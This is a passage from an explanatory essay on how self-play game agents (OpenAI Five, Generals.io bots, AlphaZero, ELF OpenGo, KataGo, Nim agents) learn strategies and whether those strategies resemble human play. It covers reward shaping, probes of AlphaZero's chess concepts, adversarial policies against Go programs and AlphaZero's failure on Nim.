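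### The world champions, the public and a second run

In April 2019, the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units. Some readers of Dotabuff's article argued that the missing heroes included those best at stopping a group attack. If those readers are right, the restricted game rewarded aggression more than the full one does.

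OpenAI then let the public play the agent for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, or 99.4% of the total. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, and without those the rate is about 99.0%. One team beat the agent ten times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that the agent did not learn during the event, so people could repeat whatever had worked. A few teams had evidently found weaknesses that ten months of self-play had not removed.

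OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun used the final version of the game and training system, and about a fifth of the computing power used for the first agent. After two months, Rerun beat the first agent in over 98% of games.

Berner and colleagues did not publish a comparison of Rerun's playing style with the original agent's, which could have shown whether two separate runs arrive at the same style. They did show both agents the first game against OG. As Rerun improved, its estimates of who would win came to match the original agent's, so the two seem to have learned to judge a position in a similar way.

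The runs differed in the effect of one item, the Divine Rapier, which a hero drops on death and an enemy can pick up. When Rerun started to use it, its play got worse. OpenAI had not seen this in the first run, perhaps because it had introduced the item in that run only after the heroes fully shared their rewards. The order in which an agent meets parts of a game can evidently affect what it learns. Both runs also used the same human-designed rewards and scripts, so even matching styles would not have shown that the game alone produces that style.

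### Playing on a team with people

In training, copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team. OpenAI then let people take over some of the heroes, without extra training for the agent, and reported that this worked surprisingly well (OpenAI, 2019). Testers said they felt supported by the program and learned from it. One of them, the commentator Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden, said that a hero the program controlled had died trying to help her.

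People played 35,466 cooperative games at the public event, according to OpenAI figures reported by Player.One. These games were modeled on an exhibition match in which two people teamed up with three heroes that the agent controlled.

The agent may have coped because much of the teamwork in Dota 2 depends on what is happening on the map. A hero under attack needs help no matter who controls it, and a tower with no defenders is a good target for any team. Training with random line-ups and equipment had also exposed the agent to many kinds of team, though never to a teammate with a different policy. Its human-like use of lanes would have made it easier for people to follow.

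It is harder to say how well the agent coped with human teammates, because OpenAI published the number of cooperative games but no win rate for mixed teams that could be compared with that of five people or five copies of the agent. Copies of one network also controlled most of the heroes in the exhibition teams, and their strong play could have made up for poor coordination with the two people.

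## Generals.io: learning from wins and losses alone

OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned without human games, but people had designed its rewards and scripts. Generals.io is a much smaller strategy game that runs in a web browser. In 2025, researchers in Prague trained an agent to play it using human games and shaped rewards. In 2026, they trained a stronger agent that used no human games and whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. If that agent also gave up early attacks for economic growth, neither human recordings nor rewards for gathering could explain it.

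### When a castle is worth buying

Two players share a square grid, up to 23 cells on a side. Each starts with one unit on a base called the general, and whoever captures the other's general wins. On each half-second turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring cell, leaving at least one unit behind. Opposing armies cancel out one for one. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has.

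A general produces one unit every second turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. The map also contains neutral castles, each guarded by 40 to 50 units. Capturing a castle uses up that many units but gives the player an extra unit every second turn from then on.

A castle therefore takes 80 to 100 turns to replace the army units lost in capturing it. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games to check their simulator, and these lasted about 390 turns on average, so a castle captured early usually has time to replace those units. Until it does, the player who captured it is weaker than a rival who captured none.

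Some invented numbers show when that matters. Suppose both players have 60 units free to move, and one spends 45 of them on a castle. If their other production is equal, we can ignore it. After t turns, the buyer has 15 + t/2 units to defend with. The rival still has 60 but loses, say, 15 on the march, because it has to leave a unit on every new cell it crosses. Its attack succeeds if

45 > 15 + t/2

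which means it has to arrive less than 60 turns after the purchase. After 40 turns, the 45 attackers meet 35 defenders and win. After 70 turns, they meet 50 and lose. Generals start at least 17 steps apart and an army moves one cell per turn, so the rival has to set out within about 43 turns.

The opponent may well notice in time, because the buyer's total on the scoreboard suddenly drops. *Welcome to Generals.io*, an anonymous guide whose author claims a top-100 rank, describes the game as over if the opponent takes the castle and holds it, since the buyer has lost the 45 units and now faces an opponent with higher production.

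Whether to buy a castle therefore depends on how aggressive opponents are. Suppose a buyer wins 65% of games if left alone and 20% if attacked inside the window, while a player who buys nothing wins 50%. Buying is worthwhile only if the chance of attack inside the window is below one in three. An agent training against copies of itself that nearly always attack would learn not to buy castles, which is the right choice against those opponents.

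### The 2025 agent and its taste for attack

Straka and Schmid first trained their agent by imitation learning on 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. They then trained it by self-play, rewarding only the final result. The agent won 68.8% of games against the imitation policy, but it settled on gathering an army and attacking.

Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports that against people, imitation alone had put the agent at about 150th on the public ranking, and the aggressive version reached the top 100. Players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat the aggressive version. It never captured a castle, so if it had learned to do so from the human recordings, it lost that behavior during self-play.

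Straka calls the aggressive style a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it make the results worse even though a very different strategy would do better. This fits the castle example, where a player who buys one castle while opponents attack constantly usually loses. The training method may also have made a very different strategy harder to learn. To save computing time, Straka and Schmid adjusted only the final parts of the network during self-play and left the rest as it was after imitation training.

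They then added a shaped reward based on this score for a position:

φ = 0.3 × land lead + 0.3 × army lead + 0.4 × castle lead

Each lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the two players' totals, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. It took territory much more effectively and sometimes used troops to capture a castle. In the last stage, the agent trained against a small pool of its past versions. The resulting agent won 70.2% of games against the one trained with shaping alone and reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

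Straka thinks shaping accounts for most of the rise from the top 100 to the top 25. The games between agents suggest the pool of opponents mattered about as much, although an improvement against other programs may not carry over to games against people.

The shaped agent is weak evidence that the game itself favours economic play. Straka reports that, with different weights in the score, one agent expanded harder, another hoarded its army and a third prioritised castles. So although this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, the designers' choice of weights strongly influenced how the agent played.

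### The 2026 agent

Straka and colleagues trained a new agent, starting from random play. It received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. It trained against itself for seven days on four GPUs, without a league or a pool of past versions.

This was possible mainly because of a faster simulator, which could play tens of millions of turns a second on one processor, compared with a few thousand for the old one. The 2025 agent learned from about 143 million moves of self-play, and the settings in the 2026 paper imply that its successor learned from at least 80 billion. With so many games, even a reward that comes once per game gives the agent plenty to learn from.

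The designers still had to help the agent get started by placing the generals close together at first. They trained it in five stages, with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart in the first and 17 to 28 in the last. The agent advanced to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

When the generals start four steps apart, an attack can end the game long before a castle has produced as many troops as it took to capture, so the agent at first learns only about attacking. If it attacked early in training and captured castles later, as the StarCraft comparison with human players would suggest, the starting positions alone could explain that order.

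The designers also chose what information to give the network. It received a record of the cells it had seen and the castles it had found, the opponent's land and army totals over the last 512 turns, and the current point in the 50-turn production cycle. These inputs reflect human knowledge of what matters in the game, but the agent had to learn how to use them, so they should influence its strategy less than the rewards for gold and towers did in Dota 2.

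The agent played 1,147 rated games on the public server over two months in 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with that period. By late September, the same version had 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu, the two highest-rated human players.

The conditions were fairer than in AlphaStar's matches. The agent saw only what a human player sees and made one move per half-second turn, like everyone else. Its opponents knew they were facing a program, and Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for weaknesses. Some players nearly matched it, including one who lost 12 games and won 9.

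The agent had fallen to second place by the time Straka wrote his account of the project. Arnold (2026) mentions in *Generals bot competition* that the maker of the competition's top agent also had the site's number-one bot.

The agent's success may not carry over to StarCraft II, where DeepMind's agent trained without human data was very weak. Generals.io has one kind of soldier and nothing to build, so an agent playing randomly is much more likely to discover something useful than it would be in StarCraft II.

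### Shaped and sparse rewards compared

The 2025 and 2026 agents differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of the reward, so Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents on 18 × 18 boards. These agents were identical except that four received a shaped reward and four a sparse one. Each trained for 24 hours on one processor and then for another 24 hours.

They compared the agents by Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games.

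| Training time | Average lead of the shaped agents | Games they won against the sparse agents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 149 points | 75% |
| 48 hours | 93 points | 65% |

The shaped agents were behind on average for roughly the first seven hours, then moved ahead in all four pairs. At 48 hours, the agents were level in two pairs, and the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. So more training reduced the need for shaping in some runs, but four pairs are too few to tell whether the lead would eventually disappear.

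Straka describes shaping less favourably, saying that the shaped agents became unstable and got worse late in training. This is based on an earlier comparison with three runs. The newer comparison does not support it, since the shaped agents were still ahead on average when training ended.

It is tempting to read the shaped agents' lead as an advantage for economic play. But the score behind their reward had changed since 2025 and no longer included castles:

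φ = 0.3 × army lead + 0.3 × land lead

The army lead now reaches its maximum of 1 when one side has 1.6 times as many units as the other. Suppose both players have 150 units and the agent spends 45 on a castle. Its army falls to 105, and the score drops by

0.3 × ln(150/105) / ln(1.6) ≈ 0.23

When the agent takes a castle, it immediately loses 0.23 in reward, compared with 1 for winning the game, and gets it back only gradually as the castle produces new units. This reward therefore discourages taking castles in the short term. The shaped agents may have been stronger because they took more land, and they may even have taken fewer castles than the sparse agents. Elo ratings are based only on game results, so they cannot show whether either is true.

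### Did the agent come to play like people?

Neither the 2026 paper nor its supplement includes castle counts, attack timings or a comparison of the agent's moves with those of human players. The published comments on the agent's style are brief. EklipZ, who hand-coded the strongest earlier bot, praised its ability to "flow army in complex situations", which describes skill more than strategy.

Straka and Schmid saw the 2025 agent capture enemy land just before the 50-turn army bonus, as experienced players do. It also dodged and feinted in ways they had not seen even from top players, and it left small islands of cells inside enemy territory from which to launch surprise attacks. These observations come from selected games. The agent was also first trained to copy people, so it may have learned its human-like habits from them.

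The rules almost guarantee some resemblance between strong agents and human players. A general starts with one unit and produces 24 more before the first payout, and each cell a player owns has to keep a unit, so a player can hold at most 25 cells by then. *Generals.io 1v1 Guide*, from a wiki written by players, recommends exactly 25 and lists openings to memorise that achieve it. Any strong agent should come close to this number, even if it has never seen a human game.

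Human and agent strategies may differ more in their use of castles. After a weekend of playing, twolfson posted tips on the code-sharing site GitHub, advising others to find a castle before the first payout and warning, "don't get too aggro". Within a few days, the beginners behind these tips had worked out a use for castles, which the unshaped 2025 agent never used. However, one of their reasons was that games without castles were boring, which would not matter to an agent. The agent also reached the top 100 without castles, so the beginners' patience is not necessarily the better strategy.

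A researcher could fairly easily test whether the 2026 agent plays like people, because Straka and colleagues have released replays of its rated games and the site stores hundreds of thousands of human ones. The test could compare how many castles the agent and similarly rated people capture, when they capture them, and how early they attack.

Checking whether the network learned to attack before it learned to capture castles would take a little more work. The training program saved a copy of the network every 500 rounds, so the researchers could test the early copies. They would have to use full-size maps, where games last long enough for a castle to be useful, because those copies trained with the generals placed close together.

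## Go and chess: known openings, found in a different order

DeepMind has tested saved copies of a chess program to find out what it learned first, and has published a rougher timeline for Go. Both games also have long written records of human play, so we can compare the order in which people and programs found their strategies. Researchers have not yet tested saved copies of the Generals.io agent.

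In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without them in 2017, and AlphaZero soon applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess.

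### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search then tries continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that have rarely been tried. This gives new, usually better probabilities, from which the program picks its move. After the program finishes a game against itself, training shifts the network's probabilities towards those of the search and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher.

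Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training reduces as

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π stands for the search's move probabilities and p for the network's. If the network gives a move 10% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the 10%.

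The network therefore learns from every move, whereas an agent with only a sparse reward learns from one number per game. This may be why the method works without human games, while DeepMind's StarCraft agent trained without human data lost to the easiest built-in opponents. But the search also needs an exact simulator and a board that both players can see, and StarCraft II hides much of the map.

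Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, list what they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules and scoring, the shape of the board, and that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They even let the program fill in its own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive), a move that all earlier programs had ruled out.

After a first training run of three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same training method but started from human games and hand-designed descriptions of the board. These results show that a program can learn to play Go well without either.

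### Corner sequences in Go

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner. In the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself during the three-day run, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found five joseki common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer.

After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner by placing a stone on the third line from both edges. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a new variation.

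The evidence for the five joseki is modest. The paper dates each one by its first occurrence, and none rises above a frequency of about 0.4% in the paper's charts. Any long sequence of exact moves will be fairly rare, but the charts don't show that the program settled on any of the five.

Leela Zero, a separate program that volunteers trained with AlphaGo Zero's method, went through something similar. Go enthusiasts counted the patterns in its games. The forum post *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training* reports that the program started playing the old form of the 3-3 invasion and later stopped. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* reports that the simple human reply to the invasion, a hane (a move that bends around the enemy stone), appeared about a third of the way through training and peaked at about two-thirds. It was then replaced by a reply that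 AlphaGo's evaluations favoured.

So at least two training runs found a human way of playing the corner and later abandoned it. The pattern is not entirely consistent, since in the forum post's data Leela Zero also seemed to give up the newer AlphaGo style of invasion, at least for a while.

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of life and death (which groups can survive), influence and territory. After 70 hours, it could handle several battles at once. These descriptions come from one published game at each stage, so they give only a rough idea of the order in which these skills appeared.

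### Why ladders came late

The clearest difference in order concerns the ladder, one of the first things human beginners learn. An attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender adds a stone to escape, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the defender runs out of space at the edge and loses the whole group. If another of the defender's stones already stands in the path, the group escapes and the attacker is left with many weak stones.

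AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, long after much subtler ideas. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied this more closely in ELF OpenGo, a program that Facebook built using AlphaZero's method. An early version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The researchers collected 100 positions in which a ladder was decisive and tested the main version on them throughout training.

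The program got better at handling ladders overall, but with large swings. It still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 search steps per move instead of the usual 1,600. Tian and colleagues concluded that it never fully mastered ladders.

A ladder is long but simple. If it crosses 12 rows diagonally, each side makes about 24 moves. Each search step adds only one new position, so reading the ladder to its end takes at least 48 steps down a single line of play, and more if the search also explores alternatives along the way.

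The network might recognise a ladder's outcome without search, but its design makes this difficult. Each of its filters covers an area of three by three points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. The network also has to work out whether that stone lies exactly on the ladder's path. Tian and colleagues suspect that such networks memorise particular ladders because their structure does not suit the general rule.

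A person can learn from a few examples to follow the ladder's diagonal and see if a stone is in the way. Most beginners also learn about ladders from a teacher or a book in their first lessons. The order in which people learn Go therefore partly reflects teaching, and people who had to discover everything by losing games might take longer to understand ladders too.

The program still beat professionals despite this weakness. In some of those games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but its opponents could not keep their advantage.

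The order of learning is hard to predict even when the training method is known. Tian and colleagues expected the program to learn the end of the game well before the opening, because the result first becomes clear at the end. Its opening moves took only slightly longer than its endgame moves to match those of people, and the delay seemed to come from a problem early in training.

### How often the program chooses the human move

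Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured likeness directly. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human amateur games. They then compared how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had played:

| Network | Matched the professional's move |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% |

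The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers said this suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

A network that had never seen a human game chose the same move as professionals about half the time, only three to five percentage points less often than a network trained to imitate people. This may suggest that the network converged on human-like play, but many positions have only one sensible move, and agreement on those shows only that both players are competent. A better test would count only positions in which several moves are about equally good.

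The share of moves on which ELF OpenGo matched professionals levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 of its 1.5 million training rounds. The program kept getting stronger after that, so its later improvement did not come from choosing human moves more often. The professional games were played from 2011 to 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the agreement cannot come from professionals copying AlphaGo.

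The self-taught network predicted the winners of professional games better, with an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the network trained on human games. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives the opposite result.) The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers gave this task very little weight when they trained the network on human games.

### Testing a chess network for human concepts

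In chess, AlphaZero learned to beat Stockfish, a champion program built on human chess knowledge, without losing any of 100 games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that during training it discovered and frequently played the 12 most common human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. Finding these openings doesn't show whether AlphaZero understands a position in human terms.

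McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a concept from the numbers inside a network. Suppose the concept is whether a player can capture the enemy queen. The researchers label up to 100,000 positions from human games with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They run each position through AlphaZero's network and record the 16,384 numbers that one of its layers produces. They then look for weights w and a constant b so that

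w · z + b

predicts the label, where z is the list of recorded numbers. For a yes-or-no concept like this one, they convert the result into a probability.

A penalty keeps most of the probe's weights at zero, because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself even if the network had not. The researchers then test the probe on positions that were not used to train it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than a simple guess.

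They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They also tried to read the same concepts from the raw board and from an untrained network. If a probe fails on both but succeeds on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation, which scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including simple ones such as whether a player still has both bishops.

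For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that from 64,000 steps on, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with a score above 0.75. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, barely appeared, though the limit on the number of weights may make pawn concepts harder to detect.

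A few concepts, such as Stockfish's score for threats, became easier to read from AlphaZero's internal activations as it got stronger, then harder again. AlphaZero may have moved beyond Stockfish's way of scoring threats, or it may have stored the same information in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

### The order of chess knowledge

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from human chess concepts, to find out which concepts affected its judgement. Material, meaning the value of the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, and control of space came later. By 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by the network's estimates were close to those in chess books.

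People also learn the values of the pieces first. One likely reason is that extra pieces help even a bad player, while a safe king matters mainly against opponents who know how to attack. The value of defence in StarCraft II similarly depends on the opponents.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between saved copies of AlphaZero before he saw these results and reached similar conclusions. The copy from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions, while the one from 32,000 steps judged it well. The copy from 64,000 steps understood king safety better and would sacrifice pieces for a lasting attack. By 128,000 steps, the program could often tell which attacks would fail, accept the sacrificed pieces and win.

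Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win a piece, before long-term positional play. The researchers tested this by having saved copies of the program play from tactical and positional openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. From then until 128,000 steps, it gained another 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the positional ones. These differences are small and could have other causes.

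The probes show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the human concept. Because the researchers chose the concepts in advance, the probes could not find ideas that people lack. When McGrath and colleagues broke the network's activity down into 720 patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The attention heads of the Generals.io agent were similarly hard to interpret.

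### Opening moves compared with five centuries of human games

White has 20 possible first moves in chess. McGrath and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's preferences among them changed during training with how human preferences changed after 1400. They used entropy, which measures how evenly a player spreads choices among the available moves:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. Raising 2 to this power gives an equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

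| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 6.8 to 8.1 |

Early human chess players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares (e4). Over the centuries, players added other first moves, especially moving the queen's pawn two squares (d4). AlphaZero instead started with all 20 possible first moves equally likely and discarded most of them.

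The change was fast once it began. AlphaZero adopted e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. Black's four most familiar replies to e4 had a combined probability of 20% at the start, as expected from random choice. This rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. By then the program had learned the basic values of the pieces, so it could probably evaluate what a good opening achieved.

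McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does not precisely repeat human history. That seems right, but AlphaZero and human players developed in different directions largely because they started from different points. An untrained network starts without the habits that every human player picks up from others. The early human record is also thin, with only 135 games from the four centuries before 1800. AlphaZero's training also adds some random moves for variety, which makes its final preferences look more evenly spread than they otherwise might.

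Fashion also influenced which openings people played. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes how eighteenth-century players valued winning with style. Some considered it ungentlemanly to decline a gambit (a sacrifice offered in the opening), and queen's pawn openings were rare. A program that learns only from results isn't rewarded for style, so there is no reason to expect it to go through such a phase.

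### Separate runs, different defences

Training AlphaZero several times shows how much the game leaves to chance. McGrath and colleagues looked at the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which White's third move brings a bishop out to put pressure on a knight. Black can reply with a6, a small pawn move that attacks the bishop, or with the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. After a million training steps, the four runs had the following preferences:

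| Training run | Berlin defence | a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence and two a6. The runs were meant to differ only in the random numbers they started from. According to the researchers, chess theorists see little difference in quality between the two replies, so early luck could easily decide which one a run practised more.

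Human players favoured a6 for a long time and thought the Berlin defence was slightly worse. That changed after Kramnik used the Berlin defence to win the world championship in 2000. If DeepMind had trained AlphaZero only once, the result could have seemed to confirm the older human view or to correct it, depending on the run.

This choice resembles a convention because either answer works, but chess players do not need to match their opponents' choice. A program that prefers the Berlin defence can play well against people who prefer a6.

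The concepts varied much less. They developed in much the same way when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second training run. In chess, separate runs seem to converge on broad matters such as the value of a queen and to differ where several moves are about equally good.

### How a weak program can beat a strong one

The strongest evidence against human-like understanding in Go comes from programs trained to find weaknesses in other Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learns through self-play and search. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

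The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. In its best-known trick, it lets KataGo surround one of its groups, then slowly surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has formed. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. The same trick worked against other top programs, and a human expert could learn it and use it without a computer's help.

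A reasonably skilled person would count the ring's liberties and see that it was in danger. KataGo therefore judges whether a group is safe differently from the way people do, although the two judgements agree in almost every normal game. Self-play probably produces few such rings, because a sensible opponent has no reason to play this way. Programs of this type also fail on Nim, a simple game with a known solution.

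Self-play ratings can hide weaknesses. A program's rating goes up whenever a new version beats the previous one, even if the new version plays worse against other opponents. Tian and colleagues found a period in ELF OpenGo's training when a broader comparison with past versions showed a decline that the self-play rating missed.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a version of KataGo that had already trained on positions like the ring, one they trained through repeated rounds against new attackers, and one they built on a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Training against known attacks evidently did not give the programs a general understanding of when a group is safe.

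### When people copy the machine

Backgammon players learned from a program before Dota 2 professionals did. Gerald Tesauro developed the program, TD-Gammon, at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, although its stronger versions also used descriptions of the board that he had designed.

With certain opening rolls in backgammon, such as a 4 and a 1, experts used to place a single piece on a point they hoped to secure, at the risk of having it hit. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that the program preferred a safer move with one of its rearmost pieces. Further analysis supported the program's choice, and leading players largely adopted it. Today's experts agree with TD-Gammon on these openings only because the experts changed their play.

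In Go, AlphaGo started to play the 3-3 invasion very early in the game. DeepMind (2017) noted that this defied conventional theory, but professional players soon adopted it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from earlier human games more often, and these new moves tended to be better than before. But the researchers used a Go program to judge quality, so a player who copied the moves a program rated highest would also score well.

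Lappo and colleagues analysed 3.45 million chess games from 1971 to 2019 and described a recent style in which players imitate computers. These players memorise long openings that they have checked with a program, and they advance their pawns in ways that look risky. People have always copied successful players, as they did with Kramnik and the Berlin defence, and now they copy programs too.

Researchers can also teach people a program's ideas deliberately. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that people lack. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play its search selected from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were new compared with human games and that they could teach to another network.

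Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved. The sample was small and practice could explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that humans can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

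## Nim, poker and Stratego: checking agents against theory

Mathematicians have completely worked out the best strategy for Nim and for very small versions of poker, so researchers can check an agent's moves against perfect play. In chess and Go, where nobody knows the best strategy, they can only compare a program like AlphaZero with people or other programs.

### The parity rule in Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

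Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 counters. To find the best move, write each number in binary, which splits it into fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

The player to move wants to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here only the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. The only winning move is to take two counters from that heap, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and makes all three columns even.

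The opponent's next move changes at least one digit in one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The player can then always make every column even again. An empty board has no 1s, so all its columns are even, and only the player who keeps making every column even can take the last counter.

### Where AlphaZero's method breaks down

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents to play Nim with AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network and a search improve each other. The boards had five, six or seven heaps holding consecutive odd numbers of counters, starting from 1. They then checked the networks' outputs against the parity rule.

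| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions in which the network correctly judged who was winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

A program that called every position a win would match the network's 90% on the five-heap board, because exactly one position in ten is lost for the player to move. The choice of moves is a better measure. With five heaps, the network picked winning moves much more often than a random player, but with seven it did hardly any better than random. The agent's rating against its own past versions rose quickly with five heaps and slowly with six. With seven, it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

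Even the five-heap agent had large gaps in its play. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take all 9 counters from the last heap. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, its network gave 97.4% to reducing the 9 to 1, which loses. The winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2, because the two 5s cancel out and, in binary, the 1 and 3 together leave a single 1 in the twos column. The program had still not found this move after more than 4 million search steps.

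Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. An agent can become a champion by memorising a few good moves and steering games into positions it has often seen. KataGo's failure to recognise the ring attack in Go suggests that much stronger programs have similar gaps.

Their explanation is that a network cannot gradually learn parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. On a Nim board with 20 places, each either empty or holding a heap of one counter, the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. Someone who can see only 19 of the places cannot say who is winning, even roughly. In chess, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead, and a network that has only learned to count pieces already plays better than one that has learned nothing.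 A network that learns nothing useful also misdirects the search, and the poor results of the search then become its training data.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test this explanation. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position on the five-heap board. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, so the trial-and-error method itself could cope with the small board. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to make the heaps last, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

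The table experiment is more convincing than the one with the changed game, because the changed game is easier in every respect, not only in lacking parity. The agents were also small, and Zhou and Riis used only one type of network, which processes the heaps in order although their order doesn't matter. They don't claim that no version of AlphaZero could master Nim. In a summary from Queen Mary University of London, Riis concludes that strong performance does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

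### Kuhn poker: one value, many strategies

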